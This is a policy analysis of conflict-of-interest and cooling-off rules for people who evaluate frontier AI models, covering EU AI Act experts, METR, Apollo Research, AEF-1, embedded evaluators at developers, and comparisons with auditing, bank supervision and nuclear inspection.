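Before the Commission adopted the regulation, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, asked it to go further. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) proposed barring experts from taking jobs with general-purpose AI developers, or forming other ties with them, for 12 months after an appointment. The aim was to stop experts from writing favourable assessments in the hope of a job.

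Uuk was more lenient about past jobs. Until August 2028, people could come straight from a developer, because so few others are qualified. After that date, a conflict of interest involving any developer in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. For the two years before that, the Commission would consider only ties to the company whose model the expert was evaluating. Uuk pointed out that other EU bodies are stricter. The European Medicines Agency checks whether experts worked in the drug industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare their interests from the previous five.

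The final text requires experts to declare their interests, which Uuk says the March draft did not do. The Commission did not adopt the one-year ban or the automatic exclusions.

Under Uuk's proposal, an engineer who left a developer to do a six-week evaluation couldn't return to the industry for a year, and Uuk doesn't suggest paying her during that time. Few people would accept those terms, so the ban would undo much of the benefit of letting industry engineers do evaluations. A shorter ban, covering only the company she evaluated, would address the risk that she favors that company in the hope of a job there, and it would deter far fewer engineers. But it would do less to protect the company's secrets from its competitors.

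### Contractors such as METR

The Commission can select its Article 92 experts through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through public procurement. It could use procurement to appoint an organisation such as METR. The Article 92 rules cover only experts appointed to evaluate a model, so they do not apply to METR's existing contract with the AI Office, which is for technical help.

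If the Commission appointed METR, the look-back would cause problems. Private evaluators can rarely test an unreleased model without signing an agreement with its developer, so almost any experienced evaluator will have had a contract with a developer in the past year. METR's free use of developers' models might also count as a shared resource. A strict rule would exclude the organisations with the most relevant experience, which is a good argument for letting the Commission weigh these ties case by case.

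The rules are less clear for a contractor's individual employees. Each "appointed independent expert" must declare her interests, but if the Commission appoints an organisation, the expert may be the organisation itself. An employee who left A two months ago might then never file a declaration with the Commission. Commission service contracts normally require contractors to prevent and report conflicts of interest, and to pass that duty on to their staff. The terms of METR's contract do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers later jobs. Otherwise, the limits on a METR employee come from her employment contract and METR's conflict-of-interest policy.

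### Evaluators that developers hire

Developers also bring in evaluators themselves, partly to comply with the AI Act. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code, developers of the most capable models commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

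To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the relevant risk and experience of testing models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets. The Code does not appear to mention staff moves, recusal or cooling-off periods, so a developer could hire the lead author of a favourable evaluation a week after receiving it and still comply.

The AI Office is now working out what "independent" should mean for external evaluators. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a draft system for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. These criteria suit organisations better than individuals. An evaluator with no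 financial link to a developer could still send that developer's former employees to test its models. The scoring system will not fill the gaps in the Article 92 rules either, because the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop excluded the scientific panel and Commission-appointed experts.

The AI Office will discuss embedded evaluators at the next workshop, in January 2027, and cooling-off periods may come up. The European Commission's *Call for participants* mentions cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators as safeguards that might be necessary. Both are optional topics, listed after the main sessions on qualifications, access and publication.

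### Three people join the same developer

Suppose a contract agent at the AI Office, a member of the scientific panel and an employee of a private evaluator all work on the Commission's evaluation of developer A's model in the spring. In September, developer A offers each of them a research job.

| | A job at A in the previous year | The new job at A | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office contract agent | The Commission weighs it before hiring her | She reports it, and the Commission may forbid it or set conditions | Nothing, as she isn't senior |
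| Panel member | Allowed if she had left A before applying | She leaves the panel and can then start | Her name, CV and declaration |
| Private evaluator's employee | The Commission may consider it if it appoints her by name | Her contract and her employer's policy decide | Whatever her employer publishes |

The recusal rule in Article 11a requires the contract agent to stop working on A's model once the prospect of a job could impair her independence. She then sends in her form and waits up to six weeks for the Commission's decision. The Commission could let her join A on condition that she doesn't contact the AI Office for a year or work on A's response to the evaluation.

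Once the panel member signs A's contract, she has a contract with a provider, even if the job starts months later. She should update her declaration and leave the panel, and the Commission can dismiss her if she doesn't. After leaving, she can help A write its response to the evaluation she worked on, as long as she reveals nothing confidential. She can also call the AI Office to argue A's case, though an American tester who had worked on a comparable government evaluation would commit a crime by making the equivalent call.

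The private evaluator's employee could do the same unless her contract or her employer's policy prevents it. If she had spent the spring with access to the weights of A's model, she would know more about it than most AI Office staff, and the Commission might not learn of her new job until she joined a call on A's behalf.

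## Conflict-of-interest policies of private AI evaluators

Private evaluators write their own conflict-of-interest rules. METR publishes its full policy and a short summary, while Apollo Research has published only part of its policy. Apollo's published rules deal mostly with money, and METR's summary deals mostly with disclosure. Neither mentions employees' past employers or the jobs they take after leaving. If an Apollo employee tests a developer's model and then joins that developer, outsiders can only assume that her contract and duty of confidentiality limit what she does there.

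### METR's test

METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. Its policy also includes a test for whether a conflict matters. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest involving people working on a risk assessment, and what those people contributed. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published all of it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes this test while criticising METR and similar organisations.

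The test has no list of relationships and no time limit, so it can cover a job that ended three years ago or a close friend at the company, neither of which is on the American list of covered relationships. The result also depends on what each person did. Suppose METR assesses developer A with a team of ten, one of whom left A four months ago. Most readers wouldn't care if she kept the servers running, but many would if she wrote the conclusion that A's safeguards work.

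The American rule depends on whether a reasonable person would doubt the tester's own impartiality, while METR's depends on trust in the whole assessment. A tester with a serious conflict but a small role could therefore satisfy METR's rule but not the American one. METR's approach seems sensible for a small organisation, as long as the tester's role really is small.

The test's weakness is that METR applies it to itself. Friendships between testers and developers' staff are common in this field, so such ties may seem ordinary to METR's staff, who have to guess how a stranger would react to them. METR could find out how strangers react by publishing the details, but this would reveal some private facts about people's relationships.

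A report that discloses no conflicts is also ambiguous, because METR promises to disclose only the conflicts it has not mitigated. It may be that nobody on the team had a conflict, or that somebody did and METR gave that person other work.

According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR also keeps its most sensitive information in internal silos to reduce the threat from insiders. This partly serves the purpose of a cooling-off period, because a tester who never saw one developer's unreleased model can't take knowledge of its weaknesses to another, but it doesn't address the risk from testers who did see the model.

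### Apollo Research's rule on financial interests

METR takes no payment from developers, whereas Apollo Research generally asks for the market rate for its work. Apollo's published rules therefore first address its own income. It refuses work if the pay depends on the result, and it refuses miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

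Only one of the four published rules concerns individual staff. Under it, Apollo recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated. The recusal covers only that evaluation, so a tester with shares in one AI company could still test a competitor's model.

A former employee who kept her shares has a financial interest, but one who sold them all last month may not, even if she is still attached to her old team. Talks about a future job are harder to classify. Under the American financial-interest statute, a company's interests count as an official's own while she is negotiating a job with it. Apollo could read its rule the same way, but the published version does not specify this. Apollo describes the four published rules as some details of an internal policy, so the full version may cover past jobs and job talks.

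As written, Apollo's rule is stricter than American law in one respect, because it sets no minimum amount. A tester with $500 of a developer's stock would have a financial interest. Anyone whose pension fund has bought Anthropic shares might have one too, now that the shares trade publicly. Apollo presumably doesn't recuse people over their pensions, but then someone there must decide which holdings require recusal, and the published rule doesn't specify who.

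Apollo also shares sensitive information with as few people as practical and gives every new project its highest privacy level by default. Like METR's silos, this reduces what any one departing employee can take to a new employer.

### The staff question in AEF-1

The closest thing to a common rule is AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. It includes a checklist that evaluators can complete for each report. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters, according to the Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). METR helped write the standard, according to its *Careers* page.

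The checklist's question about staff is whether any of those working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The system provider is the developer whose model is being tested. Including competitors is a strength, because the American one-year rule normally covers only the former employer.

Because the question includes the word "simultaneously", a tester who left the developer on Friday and joined the evaluation on Monday can truthfully answer no. So can a tester who finished a consulting contract with the developer last week, or who has signed a contract to start there next month. It is less clear how a tester on unpaid leave from the developer should answer, though she may have more reason to please the company than the others do.

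Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes this the first of several objections to the standard. He points out that conflict policies elsewhere look back over a fixed period, such as the 48 months before submission at the journal PNAS. He uses a hypothetical case to show how much the checklist could miss. A man gives his sister his shares in their AI company and leaves to found an evaluator. Their father funds both. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. He gives the company a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

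AEF-1 contains a broad condition that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A pending job offer is surely a potential conflict, so a staff member who kept quiet about one would break that condition. But a busy evaluator fills in a checklist by answering the questions on it, so a specific question about job offers would make an omission much harder to excuse.

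The Forum does not appear to have replied to this criticism, which Bak-Coleman published on 3 December 2026. People involved in the project had pointed him to AEF-1 after his first essay, apparently as evidence that they took independence seriously. In its open letter, the Forum describes AEF-1 more modestly, as one example of suitable terms, and adds that far more work will be necessary.

The staff question would be easy to fix by extending it to anyone who has worked or consulted for the developer or a competitor in the past two years, or who has discussed a job with one since the evaluation began. Most evaluators already know the answers. But more of them would have to answer yes, and some readers would take a yes as proof of bias. That may be why the industry, where so many people have moved between developers and evaluators, settled on a narrower question.

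An evaluator doesn't have to remove a staff member from an evaluation because of a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, under which a panel member with a relevant tie can join the discussion of a guideline but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could similarly let a developer's former employee explain how the developer's systems work while others write the conclusions.

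### Four testers with ties to a developer

**Job talks during an assessment.** The hardest case for METR's policy is its assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic supplied internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and let METR interview its employees. METR published the results on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

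Bak-Coleman, citing the disclosures in METR's report, says one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR therefore seems to have disclosed the talks while correctly answering "No" to the question on simultaneous employment. Since Bak-Coleman counts this person among the evaluators, METR evidently did not keep them off the assessment altogether. He doesn't say when the talks began or what the evaluator worked on. Both matter, because talks that began in late October, after the evaluator had finished a minor task, would be far less troubling than talks that ran throughout the assessment.

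The American job-seeking rules would have restricted a government tester much more, because an outside assessment published just before a share sale could well have a direct and predictable effect on the company's finances.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding might please investors but alarm regulators, so it is hard to say which answer a hopeful job applicant would have preferred to give, and no bias is evident from the result itself.

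Readers can't fully check the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. When evidence is ambiguous and secret, the conclusion depends heavily on the evaluators' judgement, so a personal interest in the company matters more. By METR's own test, a reasonable outsider would probably trust the assessment somewhat less, so METR needed at least to disclose the talks.

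Pay partly explains the appeal of jobs at AI labs. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top labs, but as a nonprofit it cannot offer shares.

Tom Cunningham worked at OpenAI before he joined METR. Bak-Coleman cites a September 2025 post as evidence of the move. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, credits Cunningham under "Evaluations and infrastructure". If he left OpenAI around the time of the post, the assessment for the report began about five months later.

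Bak-Coleman found that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job because the question didn't call for it. There is also no public sign that METR recused him from the work on OpenAI. The credit doesn't show which companies' models he worked on, so METR may have assigned him only to those of the other three. If it did, METR could easily have removed the doubt with a sentence in the report.

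At CAISI, the one-year rule would probably have barred him from testing OpenAI's models unless an official authorised it, but not from testing the other companies' models.

METR published its Hugging Face investigation on 26 August 2026. One of the investigation's leaders is married to Paul Christiano. Two weeks after publication, Axios reported that Christiano was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Curi, METR responded that he joined after the investigation ended.

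That answer is relevant, because a board seat he did not yet hold could not have influenced anyone. But people usually discuss a board seat for some time before they take it, and for a US government tester the tie would have started with those discussions. No public information shows when they began or whether the investigator knew of them during the work. METR also did not say in its answer whether it considered recusal, but it clearly did not require full recusal, since the investigator had a leading role.

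Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists Hewitt as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a report for Transluce that evaluated how models, including GPT-4o, handle mental health. The two projects covered different subjects, which weakens the tie. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so a one-year look-back might not cover the consulting, while the four-year period at PNAS probably would.

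| Case | Answer to AEF-1's staff question | METR's trust test | Rule for a US government tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator in job talks with Anthropic | No | Probably fails unless the role was minor | Recusal if the work directly affects the company's finances |
| Cunningham, previously at OpenAI | No | Depends on whether he assessed OpenAI | Recusal from OpenAI's tests for a year, unless authorised |
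| Investigator married to Christiano | No | Depends on when the board talks began | A covered relationship once those talks began |
| Hewitt, previously a consultant to OpenAI | No | Probably passes, as the subjects differ | No covered relationship after a year |

The answer to the staff question is the same in all four cases, though the ties range from slight to serious. The question is useful as a check against double employment, which is presumably rare, but readers can't use it to identify which evaluations deserve a second look.

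### Evaluators inside the developer

Embedded evaluators make these problems more pressing because they spend months among people who could hire them. In October 2026, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's terms on publication have improved. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's August report, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Under the new arrangement, METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive material.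 A veto over a report lets a company suppress the evaluator's disclosures of conflicts of interest as well as its findings.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants evaluators to be expert and independent. It defines independence as holding no equity in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally. If Anthropic applies the ban on equity to individuals, a former employee would have to sell her shares before returning as an evaluator. A job offer from a developer normally includes equity, so an embedded evaluator in job talks would be negotiating for equity she isn't allowed to own.

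Anthropic's other large arrangement doesn't fit this definition well. In September it named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a consultant who writes a harsh evaluation could damage a business relationship worth far more than her own project. Recusing her wouldn't help, because her replacement would also work for Accenture.

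The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under the letter's minimum conditions, organisations that embed evaluators should not have other significant business with frontier developers, which seems to rule out Accenture. Developers should not own or govern these organisations, and the organisations should disclose and mitigate potential conflicts and keep full editorial control. The conditions do not exclude ordinary fees, so Apollo's business model would be acceptable.

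None of the letter's conditions limits hiring. The closest is a ban on any payment or "other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". A job offered in return for a favourable report would be such a reward, but the ban applies to evaluation organisations, and nobody would put the deal in writing. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, such as lawsuits or the loss of funding, but it has no equivalent protection against developers being generous to evaluators they like.

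It isn't clear whether Anthropic's agreement with METR, or OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors, limits hiring. The simplest limit would be a promise by the developer not to approach embedded evaluators about jobs during their placement or for, say, six months afterwards. The developer would risk its reputation by breaking the promise, so this could work even if a court would not enforce a similar promise by the evaluators. Evaluators would also not have to wonder whether a social invitation from the developer's staff was an attempt to recruit them. The promise could disadvantage evaluators who wanted to change jobs, but only for a short time and only at one company.

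Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, became an embedded assessor in OpenAI's programme in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement on that ground alone. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, an assessor partly owned by one developer may learn the secrets of that developer's main rival, and a policy limited to whether each staff member works for a competitor would not detect this conflict.

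Even if nobody on its staff wants a job at a developer, an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with it, because evaluations depend on access that the developer grants voluntarily. METR was unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It let each company withdraw silently partway through, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies, but stands by its findings.

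Embedded evaluators depend on the developer for access, much as a paid auditor depends on a client for fees. Recusal can't solve this conflict, because the evaluators' whole organisation has an interest in keeping that access. The conflict could shrink if access became compulsory, or if a developer had to give a public reason for ending a placement.

### Would accounting standards force METR to recuse itself?

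Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In reply, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic if its staff had to meet the independence standards that the law sets for auditing accountants.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Starting from this disclosure, SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would generally count as conflicted. It would also matter whether the accounting firm's managers, who control her career, had such a history with managers at the audited company. If they did, recusing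 a few junior staff would not be enough.

SE Gyges also points to two financial ties. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would cost a paying customer a great deal. It also grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges acknowledges that METR has mostly cut that tie, but notes that its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving financed. Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about the Forum's members in general, arguing that the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support the evaluators.

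Some of these financial links matter more than others. The companies METR assesses give it free model access, which it needs for its work. A grant that reaches METR through two other organisations gives Anthropic's investors much less influence, and SE Gyges offers no evidence that the grant has affected a finding. The social ties are harder to dismiss because they involve the people who write and review the reports.

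The usual reply is that the field is small, and METR's staffing supports this. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, and its website lists about 25 technical staff below its leadership. The six-person team at Anthropic is equivalent to roughly a quarter of those technical staff. If METR also had to exclude everyone with a friend, a former partner or a recent job at Anthropic, it might be unable to fill the six places, whereas an accounting firm can usually find another accountant.

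A shortage of evaluators explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't give the public a reason to believe a particular finding. SE Gyges also objects that METR is too small to follow everything Anthropic's thousands of employees do.

METR's better defence is its candour, which SE Gyges praises. Much of what critics know about its conflicts, including the social ties, the shared offices and, apparently, the job talks, comes from METR's own publications. A less honest evaluator with the same conflicts would look more independent. If disclosure only brought bad press, other evaluators would disclose less, so critics have some reason to treat an admitted conflict more gently than one they had to uncover.

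*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can judge which of them are competent and hard-hitting, and developers will find it harder to get away with using overly friendly ones. On this view, an evaluator's friendships matter less if anyone can check the work. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests that readers of METR's Hugging Face report could interpret the findings about as well as Cotra could, although METR did not share its prompts or code.

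This is a good answer when the evidence is public. It was much weaker for the Anthropic assessment six weeks later, because the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. They still have to trust the evaluators' interpretation of what is missing, and one of those evaluators was in talks about a job with the company.

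SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This fits METR's policy fairly well. The firm could read the full details of each tie, including those too private to publish, and give an actual outsider's answer to the question METR's staff now answer themselves.

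## Cooling-off rules for auditors and bank examiners, and proposals for AI testing

SE Gyges's comparison with accounting concerned ties during an evaluation. Accounting also has rules on auditors who go to work for a client, and banking and nuclear power have their own ways of keeping inspectors independent. If an auditor becomes finance chief of a company she recently audited, her old firm loses the client. If a lead bank examiner joins a bank she examined, the penalty falls on her personally. A nuclear inspector can take a job at the plant she inspected, but she can work there as an inspector only for a limited time.

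To see how each rule would apply to AI, suppose a private evaluation organization places a lead evaluator inside developer A from September to November, where she directs the assessment and writes its conclusions. In December, A offers her a job, and she wants to start in January.

### Auditors who join a client

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Section 206 bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top officers worked for the firm and took part in its audit of the company during the year before the new audit began. The rule applies to the chief executive, controller, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer and anyone in an equivalent post.

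The company may still hire the auditor during the cooling-off period, but her firm then loses the company's fees, and the company has to find another audit firm, which is slow and expensive. Both therefore have a reason to make her wait, and no official has to approve her move.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules widen the list of posts to include directors, the general counsel, the treasurer and the head of internal audit. They exempt junior people who spent ten hours or less on the audit. The waiting period is one full annual audit, which the firm must complete without the auditor before she takes the post. If a company files its annual report each February, an auditor who last worked on its audit in April 2026 would still disqualify her firm if she became finance chief in December 2027, 20 months later.

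Even so, the rule would not have covered the best-known case, Enron, because its chief accounting officer had joined from its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about ten years before the company collapsed.

EU audit law restricts the individual auditor instead. The partner who led the audit of a listed company, bank or insurer must wait two years before taking a key management position there.

Neither rule would stop the lead evaluator from joining A as a research engineer. Section 206 covers people who prepare or control the accounts that their former colleagues will check. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is whoever signs the company's risk reports or runs its safety testing. If A hired her for such a post, a rule modelled on section 206 would bar her old employer from assessing A until it had missed one assessment cycle, while a rule modelled on the EU's would bar her from taking the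 post.

Section 206 could also backfire if applied to AI testing. A developer that wanted to get rid of a demanding evaluator could hire its lead tester into a senior post, which would disqualify the evaluator. A listed company has less to gain from doing this, because it must still have an audit and must tell investors when it changes auditor. An AI developer whose evaluations are voluntary can end the arrangement anyway, but hiring the lead tester would look much better than dismissing the evaluator.

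### Job talks and arrivals from a client

An auditing standard from 2000, which the US audit regulator later adopted, covers the period before an auditor accepts a job with a client. Staff must promptly report any conversation with a client about possible employment. The firm must immediately remove anyone negotiating a job with the client from the audit, then review her work to check that she was sceptical enough. If she joins the client within a year and deals regularly with the audit team, someone who did not work on the next audit must review it.

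The rules for auditors are stricter than any that private AI evaluators have published. For an accounting firm in METR's position, disclosing that one of its evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic would not have been enough.

The standard would have applied to the lead evaluator from her first conversation with A about a job. If that conversation was in October, she would have left the assessment halfway through, and someone else would have checked her notes and written the conclusions. If it was in December, she would already have finished the assessment, but her employer would still have had to review her work.

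Auditing also restricts people who move from a client to its audit firm. They can't take part in or influence the audit of any period in which they worked for the client, which prevents them from checking their own work. The American one-year recusal for government testers doesn't always prevent this, because a developer may still be using training data or safety filters that a tester built there two years earlier.

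An equivalent rule for AI would bar a former employee of the developer from testing any model whose development began before she left. The restriction could last less than a year if the developer starts afresh, or much longer if each model builds on the last. The developer would have to tell the evaluator when development began, which it may consider confidential.

### Bank examiners

Under 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), a former senior examiner may not knowingly accept pay from a bank she examined, or from a company that controls it, for one year after leaving her agency. The ban covers work as an employee, officer, director or consultant. Congress added the ban in 2004, after a Senate investigation of Riggs Bank. Riggs had kept accounts for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet and had hired the examiner who used to lead its supervision.

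The ban covers an examiner only if she spent at least two of her last 12 months at the agency as the senior examiner of that bank, or in an equivalent role, with "continuing, broad responsibility" for examining it. Under the banking agencies' rules, she must have had lead responsibility and dealt routinely with the bank's staff. An examiner who reviewed only its computer systems or its credit-card lending isn't covered, even if she learned a lot about the bank. The head of the agency can waive the ban by certifying that a waiver would not harm the integrity of supervision.

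The agency can fine a former examiner who breaks the cooling-off rule, bar her from the banking industry for up to five years, or both. The agency continues to examine the bank that hired her, which makes sense for a public supervisor because disqualifying it would leave nobody to do the work.

Dario Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, so this rule is the most natural model for the lead evaluator. She had broad responsibility at A for three months, longer than the two-month minimum. A bank lawyer might argue that a single three-month placement is not "continuing", so a version for AI should specify how long a placement must last to count. If the rule covered her, she couldn't accept pay from A until a year after she left the evaluator. Her colleague who ran only the biology tests could start at A in January.

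She could also start in January at A's main rival. The banking rule is meant to prevent examiners from doing favours for a future employer, and other laws protect what they know about banks. A developer would probably worry less about hiring a tester itself than about a rival hiring her just after she had spent three months with the developer's unreleased models.

### Nuclear resident inspectors

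The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually two per plant. They live nearby, work at the site every day and can go almost anywhere in it. They are the closest equivalent of embedded evaluators, and they face the same risk of adopting the company's point of view.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission protects its inspectors' objectivity mainly through rotation. It has long limited a posting at one plant to seven years. Managers also visit the site to look for signs that an inspector has lost her objectivity. Inspectors, their spouses and their minor children may not own shares in companies that run reactors. Inspectors who leave the government face the general federal limits on contacting their old agency, but those limits do not stop them from working at a plant they inspected.

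So this model would let the lead evaluator join A in January. Her three months at A are also far below the limit. The model would affect her earlier, by requiring her to sell any shares in A before the placement and by having a manager visit to see how she dealt with A's staff.

A shorter limit on placements, perhaps six months, would be easy to adopt, but rotation has a drawback in AI that it doesn't have in nuclear power. A nuclear inspector who moves between plants learns few secrets that one owner could use to take customers from another. An AI evaluator who spent six months at each of four developers would know more about the industry's unreleased work than almost anyone. She would be less attached to any one developer, but that knowledge would make her more valuable to all of them.

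Keeping a tester socially distant from the engineers could also make her worse at the job. Maurice Chiodo, who warned about Friday drinks, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Visits from a manager are a better safeguard than banning her from having lunch with the engineers.

| Model | Can she join A in January? | Who bears the cost |
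|---|---|---|
| Section 206 | Yes | Her old employer and A, which must part for a cycle, but only if she takes a senior post |
| EU audit rule | Yes, but not in a senior post for two years | The evaluator herself |
| Auditing standard on job talks | Yes | Her old employer, which must replace her and review her work |
| Bank examiner rule | No, not for a year | The evaluator herself |
| Resident inspectors | Yes | Nobody when she leaves |

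### The White House Accord

AI developers are about to hire outside auditors under an agreement that includes none of these rules. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control: checks on models during training and use, an internal team to verify those checks, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

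Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board review by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

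The accord has no clause on staff moves. It also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from formal qualifications for auditors, but the criticism is correct. A developer could hire an auditor in December, recruit the auditor's lead tester in February and still comply with the accord.

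The kind of firm a developer picks may therefore determine whether any employment rule applies. If the developer hires certified public accountants to give a formal opinion on its controls, their professional code generally requires them to report job talks with the developer and step aside. Desai describes a new service that combines this kind of examination with technical tests of AI agents. If the developer hires a nonprofit evaluator or a consultancy to do the same work, that code doesn't apply. Section 206 wouldn't apply in either case, because it covers only the financial audits that securities law requires.

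The safety committee of a developer's board could fill some of the gap without a new law. The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committee of each listed company to set clear policies on hiring people from the company's auditor. A safety committee could do the same for evaluators, for example by requiring its own approval before the company hires anyone who assessed it in the past year. The committee's independence from management would matter because it would be restricting its own company's hiring.

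### Bills in Congress and California

In November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its main elements are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside developers, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. None of these restricts where evaluators worked before or where they can work afterward. Amodei took the idea of resident supervisors from banking and could reasonably have included its one-year ban as well.

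The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is much more detailed. It would require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" twice a year. The director of CAISI would issue the licences and write the rules.

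The draft has no cooling-off period, recusal rule or limit on later jobs. Its closest provision is that the director would have to require "self-audit" of each organisation's personnel and leadership, to ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The lead partner would also have to certify in each report that the organisation had no conflicts of interest, as defined by the director. The director could therefore introduce any of the rules above by regulation, but would not have to.

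Requiring testers to be independent of the whole industry is a broader standard than the one for auditors, who need only be independent of the client. Read strictly, it might bar a tester who left one developer last month from assessing any other. That would address conflicts of interest between rival developers, but it could exclude most of the people capable of doing the work. The director would have to decide how recent a job must be to disqualify a tester.

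The draft would require the director to revoke the organisation's licence if a material change compromised its independence from the industry. The fines of up to $1 million a day would apply to developers, and licensed organisations would have broad immunity from lawsuits if a model they assessed caused a catastrophe. Accounting firms have no such protection, and the fear of being sued is one reason they police their own staff. The audit reports would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might never see the partner's certificate.

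The draft would leave the lead evaluator's case to CAISI. She could join A in January unless the director had written a rule against it. Her old employer would risk its licence only if the director decided that her departure, or the talks before it, had compromised the whole organisation.

Another federal proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would create a market for independent verification. Fortune (2026) argued in August that most safety expertise is now inside the developers and should over time exist outside them as well. That can happen quickly only if people leave developers to become verifiers. A law with this aim therefore needs an arrivals rule that lets them in, perhaps with a recusal from their own past work, and has more reason to restrict their return to developers.

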